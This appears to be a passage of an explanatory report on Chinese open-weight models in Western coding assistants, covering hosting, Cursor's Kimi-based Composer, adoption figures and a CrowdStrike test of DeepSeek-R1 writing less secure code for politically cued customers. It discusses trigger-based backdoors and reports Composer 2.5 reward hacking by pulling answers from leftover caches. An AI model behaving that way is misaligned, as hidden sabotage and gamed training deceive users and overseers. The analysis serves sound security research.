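# Chinese Open-Weight Models in Coding Assistants and Influence over Western Software

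## How a model's output reaches shipped software

A coding assistant is a program that writes and edits software at a developer's request. It can be an editor, a plug-in for an editor, or an agent that works through a task with little supervision. In each case a large language model generates the code, one fragment of text at a time. Many assistants that Western developers use run on models from the Chinese companies Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM). KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reports that two of the most popular American assistants do so. People dispute whether a model's origin gives its maker, the Chinese state or anyone else some influence over the software that Western companies ship. The answer depends a good deal on how code gets from the model into the product.

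### Weights, services and clients

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and modify its weights. Makers seldom publish the training data as well, so users usually have no record of how the model was made. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights and Kimi K2 has a trillion, too many for reading them to be much help, so outsiders learn what such a model does mostly by running it.

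Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. The starting model is called the base model, and continued training is any training a later developer adds, from fine-tuning on a company's own code to reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that, for example, pass a set of tests. The result may carry an American brand even though a Chinese laboratory trained the base model. To test how much of a base model's behaviour survives continued training, researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models and then trained them further.

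The smallest open-weight models fit on a phone, but the large ones need powerful servers, so many developers rent access from a host, a company that runs the weights and answers requests over the internet. The host can be the model's maker, with servers in China, or an American firm that has a copy of the weights. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division added six open-weight models to Bedrock, its hosting service, all from Chinese makers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026).

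So there are three separate things that people may mean by "using a Chinese model", and they carry different risks. The weights can shape the text that comes out, and they take that tendency with them to any server. When the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, for instance, the model refused certain coding requests even in its raw downloaded form, according to SecurityBrief UK, so DeepSeek's app and servers cannot have been the cause. But weights have no network connection of their own. (The file that holds them can be another matter: F5's *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, a guide from a security vendor, advises against opening untrusted files in the Pickle format, which can run code on loading, and prefers formats that hold only data.)

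A hosted service adds an operator who receives every prompt and could log it, or swap in a different model without telling anyone. The assistant's client program, which runs on the developer's own machine, has the widest reach. According to Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, it can execute commands, modify files, install packages, and call outside services. An attacker who takes over the client gets those powers whichever model it uses.

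### One function, from prompt to product

Suppose a developer at an American company wants a function that saves a customer's uploaded file under the name the customer gave it. She uses Kiro, AWS's coding assistant, and picks Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next from the menu. These models run in northern Virginia, according to Kiro's *DeepSeek, MiniMax, and Qwen now available as open weight model options*.

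The assistant assembles a prompt from her request, pieces of the surrounding project and any standing instructions, and sends it to the host. The host runs the prompt through the weights and returns code. Suppose the code joins the name of the upload folder to the customer's file name without any checks. A customer who puts "../" at the front of the name can then write a file outside the folder. This kind of vulnerability, a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit, is called path traversal. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers over changes that five AI assistants had made to public projects. Path traversal was the most frequent security warning, with 8,677 cases.

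The assistant writes the code into the project and may also run tests or add a dependency, an outside package that the program needs to run. The developer reads or skims the result, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, and a colleague may comment on it. A build system then fetches the dependencies, combines them with the company's code and produces the version that goes to customers.

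Alibaba trained the weights but controls nothing after that. AWS controls the server and the assistant, the company shipping the software controls its review, build and release, and outside developers control the packages. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock copies each provider's software into accounts the provider cannot access, so the provider sees neither prompts nor outputs. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock share prompts and outputs with model providers, and certain models require that setting.

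This arrangement strictly limits what a model's maker could do on purpose. After release, the maker cannot choose a target, correct a failed attempt or observe the results. Any behavior it wants must already be in the released weights, and must either affect every user or be triggered by something in the prompt.

Hosting in Virginia also removes most of a separate risk, the exposure of the user's data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that a start-up which builds its assistant on DeepSeek's own servers sends pieces of its private code to China with every request. This risk would exist even if the model returned perfect code, and for some companies it is greater than the risk from the code itself. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that running the model locally or with a trusted host significantly reduces data exposure, but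 neither measure changes the code the model returns.

Commercial dependence gives the makers of Chinese models some leverage over Western firms, but it doesn't introduce flaws into software. A downloaded model keeps working, but it becomes outdated, and a company that has built its product on Qwen will want the next version. Alibaba may not publish that version, or may attach different terms. It licensed some versions of Qwen 2.5 for research only before it moved to a permissive licence with Qwen3, and Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open releases.

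### Four explanations for a flaw

When a tester finds that a Chinese model has written insecure code, the most mundane explanation is ordinary error, in which the model repeats the many mistakes in the public code it learned from. The flaw could also be an unintended side effect of training. For example, training a model to avoid a political subject might make its code worse whenever that subject appears in the prompt. Third-party tampering means that someone other than the maker altered the training data, the weights or the files. Deliberate influence means that the maker, or a state acting through it, intended the effect. The form of deliberate influence people fear most is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger (a word, a date, a type of user) is present.

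The easiest first step is to compare a Chinese model with others. Ordinary errors should appear at similar rates in models of similar ability from any country, and should not depend on who is asking. Tools from outside China make them too. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) scanned 7,703 public files whose comments credited ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Tabnine or Amazon CodeWhisperer, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the code. Any claim about a Chinese model has to be judged against this kind of background rate of flaws.

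To check for tampering, the tester compares the copy in use with the maker's original. If only the copy misbehaves, suspicion falls on whoever handled it in between. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* treats such tampering as the same problem for Qwen and DeepSeek as for Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, which seems right. Fedasiuk cites a technique, disclosed by Pillar Security in July 2025, for hiding malicious instructions in a common type of model file. The technique put 1.5 million files at risk, but that figure does not count actual attacks. Comparing copies also can't detect poisoned examples that an outsider got into the training data, because the maker's original then has the same flaw.

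Side effects and sabotage are much harder to tell apart, because both sit in the official weights and can depend on a cue in the prompt. A side effect would probably be messy. Many related words would trigger it, the flaws would vary, and the model might also refuse the task or do it badly in ways useless to an attacker. A deliberate backdoor should have a narrow trigger and repeatedly produce the same exploitable flaw in otherwise good code. These are only tendencies, since a careful saboteur could imitate a side effect and an accident could resemble a deliberate backdoor. Outputs alone can make one explanation more likely, but proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as planted examples in the training data, internal documents, or an attacker exploiting exactly that flaw. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate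 backdoors in advanced AI systems. This is some evidence against such backdoors, but it does not rule them out, because weights are so hard to inspect.

### From a test result to an exploitable flaw

An effect that shows up in a test still has some way to go before it matters to a customer. One can write the number of extra exploitable flaws as a product:

extra exploitable flaws = N × w × c × d × s × e

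Here N is the number of functions that a group of companies ships in a year, and w is the share of them that the model writes. A share c of the prompts behind those functions contains the relevant cue. The cue adds d flaws per output compared with the same prompt without it. A share s of those flaws survives review, and an attacker can find and exploit a share e of the ones that remain. Each share applies only to what the previous step let through, so averages can mislead. For example, a flaw designed to look innocent will presumably survive review more often than a typical mistake.

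Most of the available figures for w cover AI in general. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to spot AI-generated Python functions in 80 million changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for American contributors at the end of 2024 as 29–30%. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of AI-generated files in 1,000 popular projects between 25% and 45%, depending on the programming language. I would not rely on that paper's numbers, since its detector was right only about 72% of the time on a test set that was half human and half AI. At that accuracy, it flags nearly 29% of purely human files as AI-generated, more than the 25% the paper reports for Java.

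Most available estimates of how much code is AI-generated cover AI in general, not Chinese open-weight models specifically. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to spot AI-generated Python functions in 80 million changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for American contributors at the end of 2024 as 29–30%. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of AI-generated files in 1,000 popular projects between 25% and 45%, depending on the programming language. This range deserves little weight, because the detector was right only about 72% of the time on a test set that was half human and half AI. At that accuracy, it flags nearly 29% of purely human files, which is more than the study's 25% figure for Java.

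Counting the traces that coding assistants leave behind underestimates their use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that a search for bot accounts alone undercounts Anthropic's Claude Code by a factor of 30. The largest figures for AI-written code come from AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. But these companies have their own models, so their figures are not evidence of how much Chinese models are used.

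The value of c depends on the cue, and outsiders can hardly measure it because hosts and assistant makers hold the prompts. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes a May 2026 test in which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton used prompts where the user appeared to work for the US government. Such a cue would be common at a federal contractor and rare at a games studio. Ordinary errors need no cue, so their c is 1.

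The value of d comes from controlled experiments. For a sense of the background rate, Liu and colleagues found at least one new security issue in 5,142 of 302,579 AI-authored changes, or 1.7%. Their count includes risky patterns that nobody could exploit as they stand.

Human review is an incomplete check on code. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in open-source AI projects, a human other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines have roughly halved since early 2024.

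Code reviewers may not be looking for vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easy flaw, though many of those who knew the change contained one could find it. In an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and Aeberhard (*Less is More*, 2022) found that asking participants to focus on security made detection eight times as likely. A company that distrusts its model can therefore lower s with little effort by asking reviewers to focus on security.

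What happens in real projects is less clear. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 such requests. Among those from Cursor, 11.1% of the accepted requests had a detectable issue, compared with 20.0% of the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still present in the latest version of the code. However, nine-tenths of all the issues they identified were untidy code rather than security problems, so the 22.7% figure does not estimate the share of security problems that persist.

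As for e, a flaw in public code is easy to look for. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) searched GitHub for one path traversal pattern and sent 433 projects a fix. Maintainers accepted 46 of the fixes. Two who declined said their code was only for development and never ran in production, so a flaw can be real and still give an attacker nothing. In private code, an attacker usually has to probe the running product from outside, though someone who planted the flaw would know what to try.

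This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Of a million functions, a model writes 100,000. When a cue is present, it adds one flaw to half of the model's outputs, which would be a very large effect in any laboratory study. Of these flaws, 40% survive review, and attackers can use a tenth of those that survive. The two columns differ only in how often the cue occurs.

| | Cue in 1 of 10,000 prompts | Cue in 1 of 5 prompts |
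|---|---|---|
| Functions the model writes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Functions whose prompt has the cue | 10 | 20,000 |
| Extra flaws | 5 | 10,000 |
| Flaws that survive review | 2 | 4,000 |
| Flaws an attacker can use | 0.2 | 400 |

If the same model also makes ordinary errors in 2% of its functions, those errors leave 80 usable flaws under the same assumptions. That is 400 times as many as the rare cue causes and a fifth as many as the common cue causes. The experiment that measured d would give the same result whether the cue was rare or common.

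The product of these figures is a number of flaws, which a saboteur may not care about. If the rare cue happens to single out one defence contractor, even an average of a fifth of a flaw per year could be useful. But the maker would have had to choose that cue before release, and with the model running on an American server, the maker would normally see neither the triggering prompt nor the resulting code.

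## Which coding tools run on Chinese models

Estimating how much shipped code Chinese models write requires knowing which products contain them, and vendors do not always disclose this. A Chinese model can get into a coding tool in three ways. A small model can run on the developer's laptop and complete her code as she types. An assistant can offer a large one in its menu, next to models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Or a company can train a Chinese model further and sell the result under its own name, in which case the developer may not know where the model came from.

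### Completion on the developer's own machine

Language models normally write from left to right, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A programmer in an editor usually has code on both sides of the cursor. Suppose she has written this function and left one line blank:

```
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    ____
    return total / len(numbers)
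```

A model that could see only the lines above the gap might well write `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`, which is correct but makes her last line pointless. If the model can also see the last line, it has to define `total`, so the natural completion is `total = sum(numbers)`.

Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to do this without changing how it works. The trainers cut a file at two random points into a prefix A, a middle M and a suffix B. They then rearrange the pieces in the order A, B, M, with special markers between them, and train the model to predict the next token as usual. By the time the model reaches M it has seen both sides of the gap, so it learns

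p(M | A, B) = p(m₁ | A, B) × p(m₂ | A, B, m₁) × …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the tokens of the missing piece. In use, the editor sends the code above and below the cursor as A and B, and the model continues from there.

DeepSeek's first coding models used this method. In the technical report *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), Guo, Zhu and colleagues report testing several proportions of rearranged files. Rearranging all of them gave the best gap-filling but the worst ordinary completion, and the team settled on half. Alibaba released its own family of coding models later that year, which Hui, Yang and colleagues describe in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

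| | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.3 to 33 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion, in six sizes |
| Training | 2 trillion tokens, from scratch | 5.5 trillion tokens, on top of the general Qwen2.5 models |
| Disclosed mix | 87% code, 10% English text about code, 3% Chinese text | 70% code, 20% general text, 10% mathematics |
| Licence | Commercial use allowed, with a list of prohibited uses | Apache 2.0 (few conditions), except the 3-billion size, for research only |

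Both teams say most of the code came from public GitHub projects. Alibaba's team also had an earlier Qwen model write synthetic examples and kept only those that ran. As usual, neither company published the files.

Western tools adopted the small models for local completion, where a suggestion has to appear within a fraction of a second. Tabby, an assistant that companies can run on their own servers, offers models from both families. Continue, an open-source plug-in, has recommended the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder for completion on a laptop. In February 2025, the makers of Zed, an American code editor, released Zeta, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that they had trained to predict a programmer's next edit, and they disclosed which model it was based on.

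With local completion, no prompt leaves the machine, and the model receives little besides the surrounding code. It therefore gets a cue about who the software is for only if that code contains one, for example in a copyright notice or a package name. Developers also see each suggestion before accepting it, and they are likely to give it much more attention than a change of several hundred lines by an agent.

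### Models in the menu

The larger Chinese coding models of 2025 and 2026 are too big to run on a laptop. Alibaba's biggest Qwen3-Coder, from July 2025, has 480 billion weights. Like most of its rivals, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights (35 billion) for each token. That makes it fairly cheap to run for companies that already have the servers, as American hosts do. KrASIA reported that by late 2025 Together AI had deployed Qwen3-Coder, the web-hosting company Vercel had added Z.ai's GLM-4.6, and the chipmaker Cerebras was about to promote GLM-4.6 as one of its main models.

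Coding assistants that offer Chinese models include Kiro, which has DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen models, and Cursor, an American code editor with a built-in agent. By July 2026, Cursor had added Moonshot's Kimi K3 for long-running agent work, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation. Cursor recommended K3 for new work and kept the older Kimi K2.7 Code as a cheaper option. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, competes with these model makers through its own open-weight series, MiMo.

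A developer who leaves model selection on automatic, rather than picking Kimi from a menu, may not know whether she is using it. The same log describes a Cursor Router that selects a model according to whether the customer wants low cost, high capability or a balance. The entry does not list the models the router chooses from, so it is not evidence that automatic requests go to Kimi. But the router does mean that a menu setting may not identify the model behind a given line of code.

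Developers can also connect a Chinese model to a coding assistant themselves. In September 2025 Z.ai began selling a subscription, at the equivalent of $2.80 to $28 a month, that supplies GLM to more than ten major coding tools. According to KrASIA, it costs about a tenth as much as its American counterparts and brings in over $14 million in annual recurring revenue. The coding tool may be American, but Z.ai runs the model, so the hosting safeguards of Bedrock or Kiro do not apply. An employer that audits only which editors its staff have installed would not detect that they are using Z.ai's service.

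### Products that did not name their base

In late October 2025, two American companies announced their own coding models within days of each other. Cursor announced Composer, and Cognition, which owns the coding assistant Windsurf, announced SWE-1.5. KrASIA reported that users discovered both were "running on Chinese-made AI systems", but the evidence it gives does not fully support that claim.

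The article says that Windsurf "confirmed" Z.ai as the supplier of SWE-1.5's core model, but it describes only Z.ai's X account reposting Windsurf's announcement with a congratulatory note. Cognition, which trained SWE-1.5, confirmed in its own announcement that it started from a leading open-source model. That model was likely GLM, since Z.ai presumably had some reason to celebrate, and Cerebras, which served SWE-1.5, was preparing to promote GLM-4.6 at the same time. It is a guess that the version used was GLM-4.6.

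The evidence that the first Composer was built on a Chinese model is weaker. Developers in several countries noticed Chinese text in Cursor-generated code. A Chinese base model would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can let a model switch languages while it reasons, and in early 2025 users saw OpenAI's o1, an American model, reasoning in Chinese. Training on text written by a Chinese model could also have this effect.

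A much better clue turned up with the next version. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post called the model "frontier-level" at coding and, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), did not name an outside base. A user who probed the address that Cursor used for OpenAI-style requests then found this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

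Anysphere makes Cursor. The rest of the label seems to mean Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning ("rl"), probably followed by a date, 17 March, and a training step. The label could in principle be left over from another experiment, but it is far more specific than a few Chinese characters in the output.

On 20 March, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do so for the next model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model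 and explained why Cursor chose it.

The omission may also have conflicted with Moonshot's licence. Kimi K2.5's licence is permissive, but it requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its interface. Cursor's annualised revenue is reportedly above $2 billion, according to The Indian Express, or about $170 million a month. Moonshot did not complain, and said that Cursor used the model through the American host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have had its own terms, but the companies have not published any.

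Fireworks was involved in training Composer as well as running it. Moonshot's post describes Fireworks' service as a platform for both reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model). *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, presents Composer as a joint effort by Cursor and Fireworks engineers. Cursor's users were therefore sending prompts to Cursor and its American host, and nothing in the arrangement as described requires Moonshot to receive them.

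### How much of Composer is still Kimi

Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released on 18 May 2026, Cursor puts its own share at 85% and names Kimi K2.5 openly as the starting point. If both figures count the base in the same way, they imply the following, with Moonshot's original training as the unit:

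| | Moonshot's training | Cursor's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (base is 25%) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Composer 2.5 (base is 15%) | 1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

So Cursor nearly doubled its own training between the two versions. Both shares are the company's claims, and it had an obvious interest in playing down the base model's role. Still, they are not implausible for a firm training at this scale.

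The compute figures do not measure how much of Composer's behaviour comes from Kimi. A long run of reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute to improve a few skills while leaving the way the model handles, say, files in Java mostly unchanged. A short run on the right examples can also change a particular habit a lot.

The technical report gives more detail on what Cursor did. Cursor's engineers chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, partly for how well it ran and partly for its results on three internal tests. The tests measured how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding, and how well they kept track of state. The report does not mention a security comparison in its account of the choice. The engineers then continued pretraining the model on a large mix of data, mostly code. They used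 sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this training and sequences of up to 256,000 for a smaller part, then finished with a short round on selected coding tasks.

Cursor had first tried the recipe on another Chinese model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. It trained three versions further, each with a different amount of compute, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it. This gives Cursor a reason to care about the quality of its base model, since later training builds on the knowledge already there.

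During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, and the training shifted its weights towards the better attempts. The reward for code depended on how correct and succinct it was and how well it followed software engineering principles. Whether that last criterion covers security depends on how Cursor scored it. The engineers also watched for odd habits that emerged, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments, and added rewards to discourage some of them.

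This procedure removes faults that Cursor notices or that lower a solution's score, so it may miss a vulnerability in tidy, working code. Because training could change all the weights, Kimi's original habits could also have faded without anyone trying to remove them. The compute shares don't show whether such habits survived or faded. Finding out would require experiments that plant a behaviour in a model and then keep training it.

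Continued training also introduces new behavior. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor warned that this had made it more prone to reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In one type of exercise, the trainers deleted a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes found the answer in a leftover cache or decompiled Java files. If a later audit found Composer cutting corners in a customer's project, Cursor's training would be a more likely cause than Moonshot's.

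That audit would be hard for outsiders to run. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and test it, but handyai notes that Composer 2.5 was available only inside Cursor, with no public programming interface and no system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. A customer therefore depends on two sets of unpublished training data, one from Moonshot and one from Cursor. Cursor also says it trains Composer on real user interactions and releases improved versions several times a day, so a test result may not hold a month later.

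### What Cursor runs now

Cursor had reasons to stop depending on Kimi, and it has had the resources to do so since SpaceX bought it. SpaceX, which had already merged with Elon Musk's company xAI, completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips.

Cursor had begun work on a replacement earlier. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company was training a much larger model from scratch, with no open-source base, and expected to release it within weeks. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes it as the first model that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division built together. The timing suggests that these are the same model, though neither article says so.

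According to a help page for Grok 4.5, Cursor is not retiring Composer, which "remains Cursor's fast, cost-efficient model for everyday coding". Cursor's *Available models* page, which must date from after August because it includes Grok 4.7, lists the company's own models as Composer 2.5 and three versions of Grok. Customers on the Free and Plus plans get only these, so they choose between Grok and a model that began as Kimi. The more expensive plans add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

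On 30 November 2026 the product became Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX promised to keep a choice of models, and that its terminal tool now supports Anthropic's and Google's models along with some open-weight ones. It is uncertain how long the Chinese models will remain. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that two House committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor told them it would "explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk, but gave no date.

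Cursor nearly lost an American supplier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, from 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. On 12 November, OpenAI granted a temporary extension. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that by 3 December the two sides had a new deal that keeps OpenAI's models in the product.

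The episode helps explain why tool makers like open weights. Windsurf had a similar experience in 2025, when Anthropic cut off its access amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model at the end of a notice period, or sooner, but Moonshot had no practical way to take back the weights of Kimi K2.5. If commercial dependence is a form of influence, dependence on American suppliers probably counts too.

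### What the adoption figures count

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The investigation drew on document requests and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the firms' uses included customer assistance and taking inventory as well as coding. Three large firms are enough to show that the practice exists at scale, but not how common it is across the economy, and some of the uses, such as customer assistance, do not involve writing software.

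Download counts are a much broader measure. In the year to August 2025, Chinese makers accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and American companies for about 16% (Longpre et al., *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). The site counts requests for certain files in a model's folder, so an automated test system that fetches a small Qwen model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year without producing any code that anyone ships. A host that downloads Kimi once, meanwhile, can serve it to a million developers.

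Counts of derivatives, the models on the site that list another model as their base, have a similar problem. Many derivatives are compressed copies or hobby projects that few people use. Composer 2.5 may be the most commercially important derivative of Kimi K2.5, but it isn't counted because Cursor has never published its weights there.

Data from routers, services that pass requests on to many different models through one connection, come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of tokens in an average week over roughly a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. KrASIA cites figures from PPIO, a Chinese cloud company, showing that GLM peaked above 10% of usage in the third quarter of 2025, while Kimi held between 2% and 5%. The article does not define the total behind those percentages.

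Token counts are only a rough measure of shipped code. Most of the tokens in an agent's session are material it reads, often the same files repeatedly, and much of what it writes is not in the final version. OpenRouter's figure covers role-play and translation as well as programming, although KrASIA notes that four of the five most used products on the service in September 2025 were coding tools. People who use a router are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheap model. Large companies often buy directly from a model maker or a cloud provider, and Composer traffic does not pass through OpenRouter.

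Companies that make coding assistants have better numbers but publish few of them. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said in August 2026 that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He was arguing that losing OpenAI's models would do little damage, and he did not say whether traffic meant users, requests or tokens. Cursor has not published a breakdown of the other 95% or so, which is spread across models including Anthropic's, Google's, Grok, Composer and the Kimi models in its menu.

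There appears to be no published estimate of the share of shipped Western code that Chinese models or their derivatives write. That share depends on how much code AI writes and how much of it comes from those models. AI wrote an estimated 30% or so of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub at the end of 2024. If Chinese models or their derivatives wrote 2% of those AI-written functions, they would account for 0.6% of all the new functions; if they wrote 20%, they would account for 6%. The 2% and 20% figures are hypothetical, and the public data do not clearly favour either. To narrow the range, Cursor, Kiro and their competitors would have to report how many accepted lines came from each model, counting Composer under Kimi.

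## Experiments that change who the code is for

Four teams have tried to measure d, the quantity in the formula for exploitable flaws that represents how many extra flaws appear when a prompt names a particular customer. They give a model the same programming task many times, change only who the prompt says the program is for, and count the flaws. A model's output varies from run to run, so the counts under two prompts will nearly always differ a little. How much a difference means therefore depends on how many programs each team scored and how many comparisons it made.

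### Political trigger words and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company's researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 outside DeepSeek's app and servers. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography, and began every prompt with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". To that line they added a type of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

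CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the line. It lists 13 named organisations, 12 general settings and nine political details, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two lists. These make 121 versions if only the general settings were combined with a political detail (13 + 12 × 9). With 50 tasks, each run five times, every version produced 250 answers.

Another language model then graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this LLM judge, a person graded 85 answers and agreed with it about 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. They disagreed on about eight answers, and the sample is too small to show whether the judge was equally accurate for every kind of customer. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see the customer's name.

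R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no customer was named, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%. The company says that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no rates for these cases.

The Tibet prompt differs from the plain prompt in two ways, since it mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system, and software for industrial equipment may have its own typical mistakes. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that mentions a control system but no particular place. CrowdStrike presumably ran that version but did not publish its rate. CrowdStrike also tested customers "run by the Islamic State" but did not publish that rate either, which would help show whether R1 reacts to Chinese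 politics or to any group with a bad reputation.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur organisation. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. The team repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, though CrowdStrike described them as much milder.

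CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and reported similar and often more extreme results. This could mean that an American base model can pick up the tendency from a Chinese model's text alone, in which case a list of base models would not reveal it. But smaller models may also be more easily distracted by irrelevant words. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates with the political details added, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

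### How much a rise from 19% to 27.2% proves

The published rates allow a rough significance test. This one is an illustration, not CrowdStrike's own analysis, which the company has not published. Assume that the judge scored 250 answers under each of the two prompts and that all the answers are independent. Across both prompts, 23.1% of answers are then vulnerable, and:

standard error = √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038

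z = (0.272 − 0.190) / 0.038 ≈ 2.2

z is the size of the gap in standard errors. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for a single test.

However, there were 120 other versions to compare with the plain prompt. Even if none had any effect, about six would pass a 5% test by luck on average, and a company would naturally choose a striking one for its summary. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, z must reach about 3.5 to pass, so the Tibet prompt would have needed to produce vulnerable code about 33% of the time.

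This correction may be too strict. The researchers would not need it if they had picked the Tibet prompt in advance. They could also have pooled the answers to all 12 prompts that mention Tibet. With the resulting 3,000 answers on each side, even a rise from 19% to 22% would have a z of about 2.9. So the general claim about Tibet may be better supported than the example CrowdStrike published, but outsiders would need the full results to check it.

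The assumption of independence is also not strictly true, because every prompt uses the same 50 tasks five times. Comparing the prompts task by task could make the test more sensitive. But 50 tasks are a fairly small sample of what programmers might ask for, so extending the result to other work is riskier.

### A replication that found no difference

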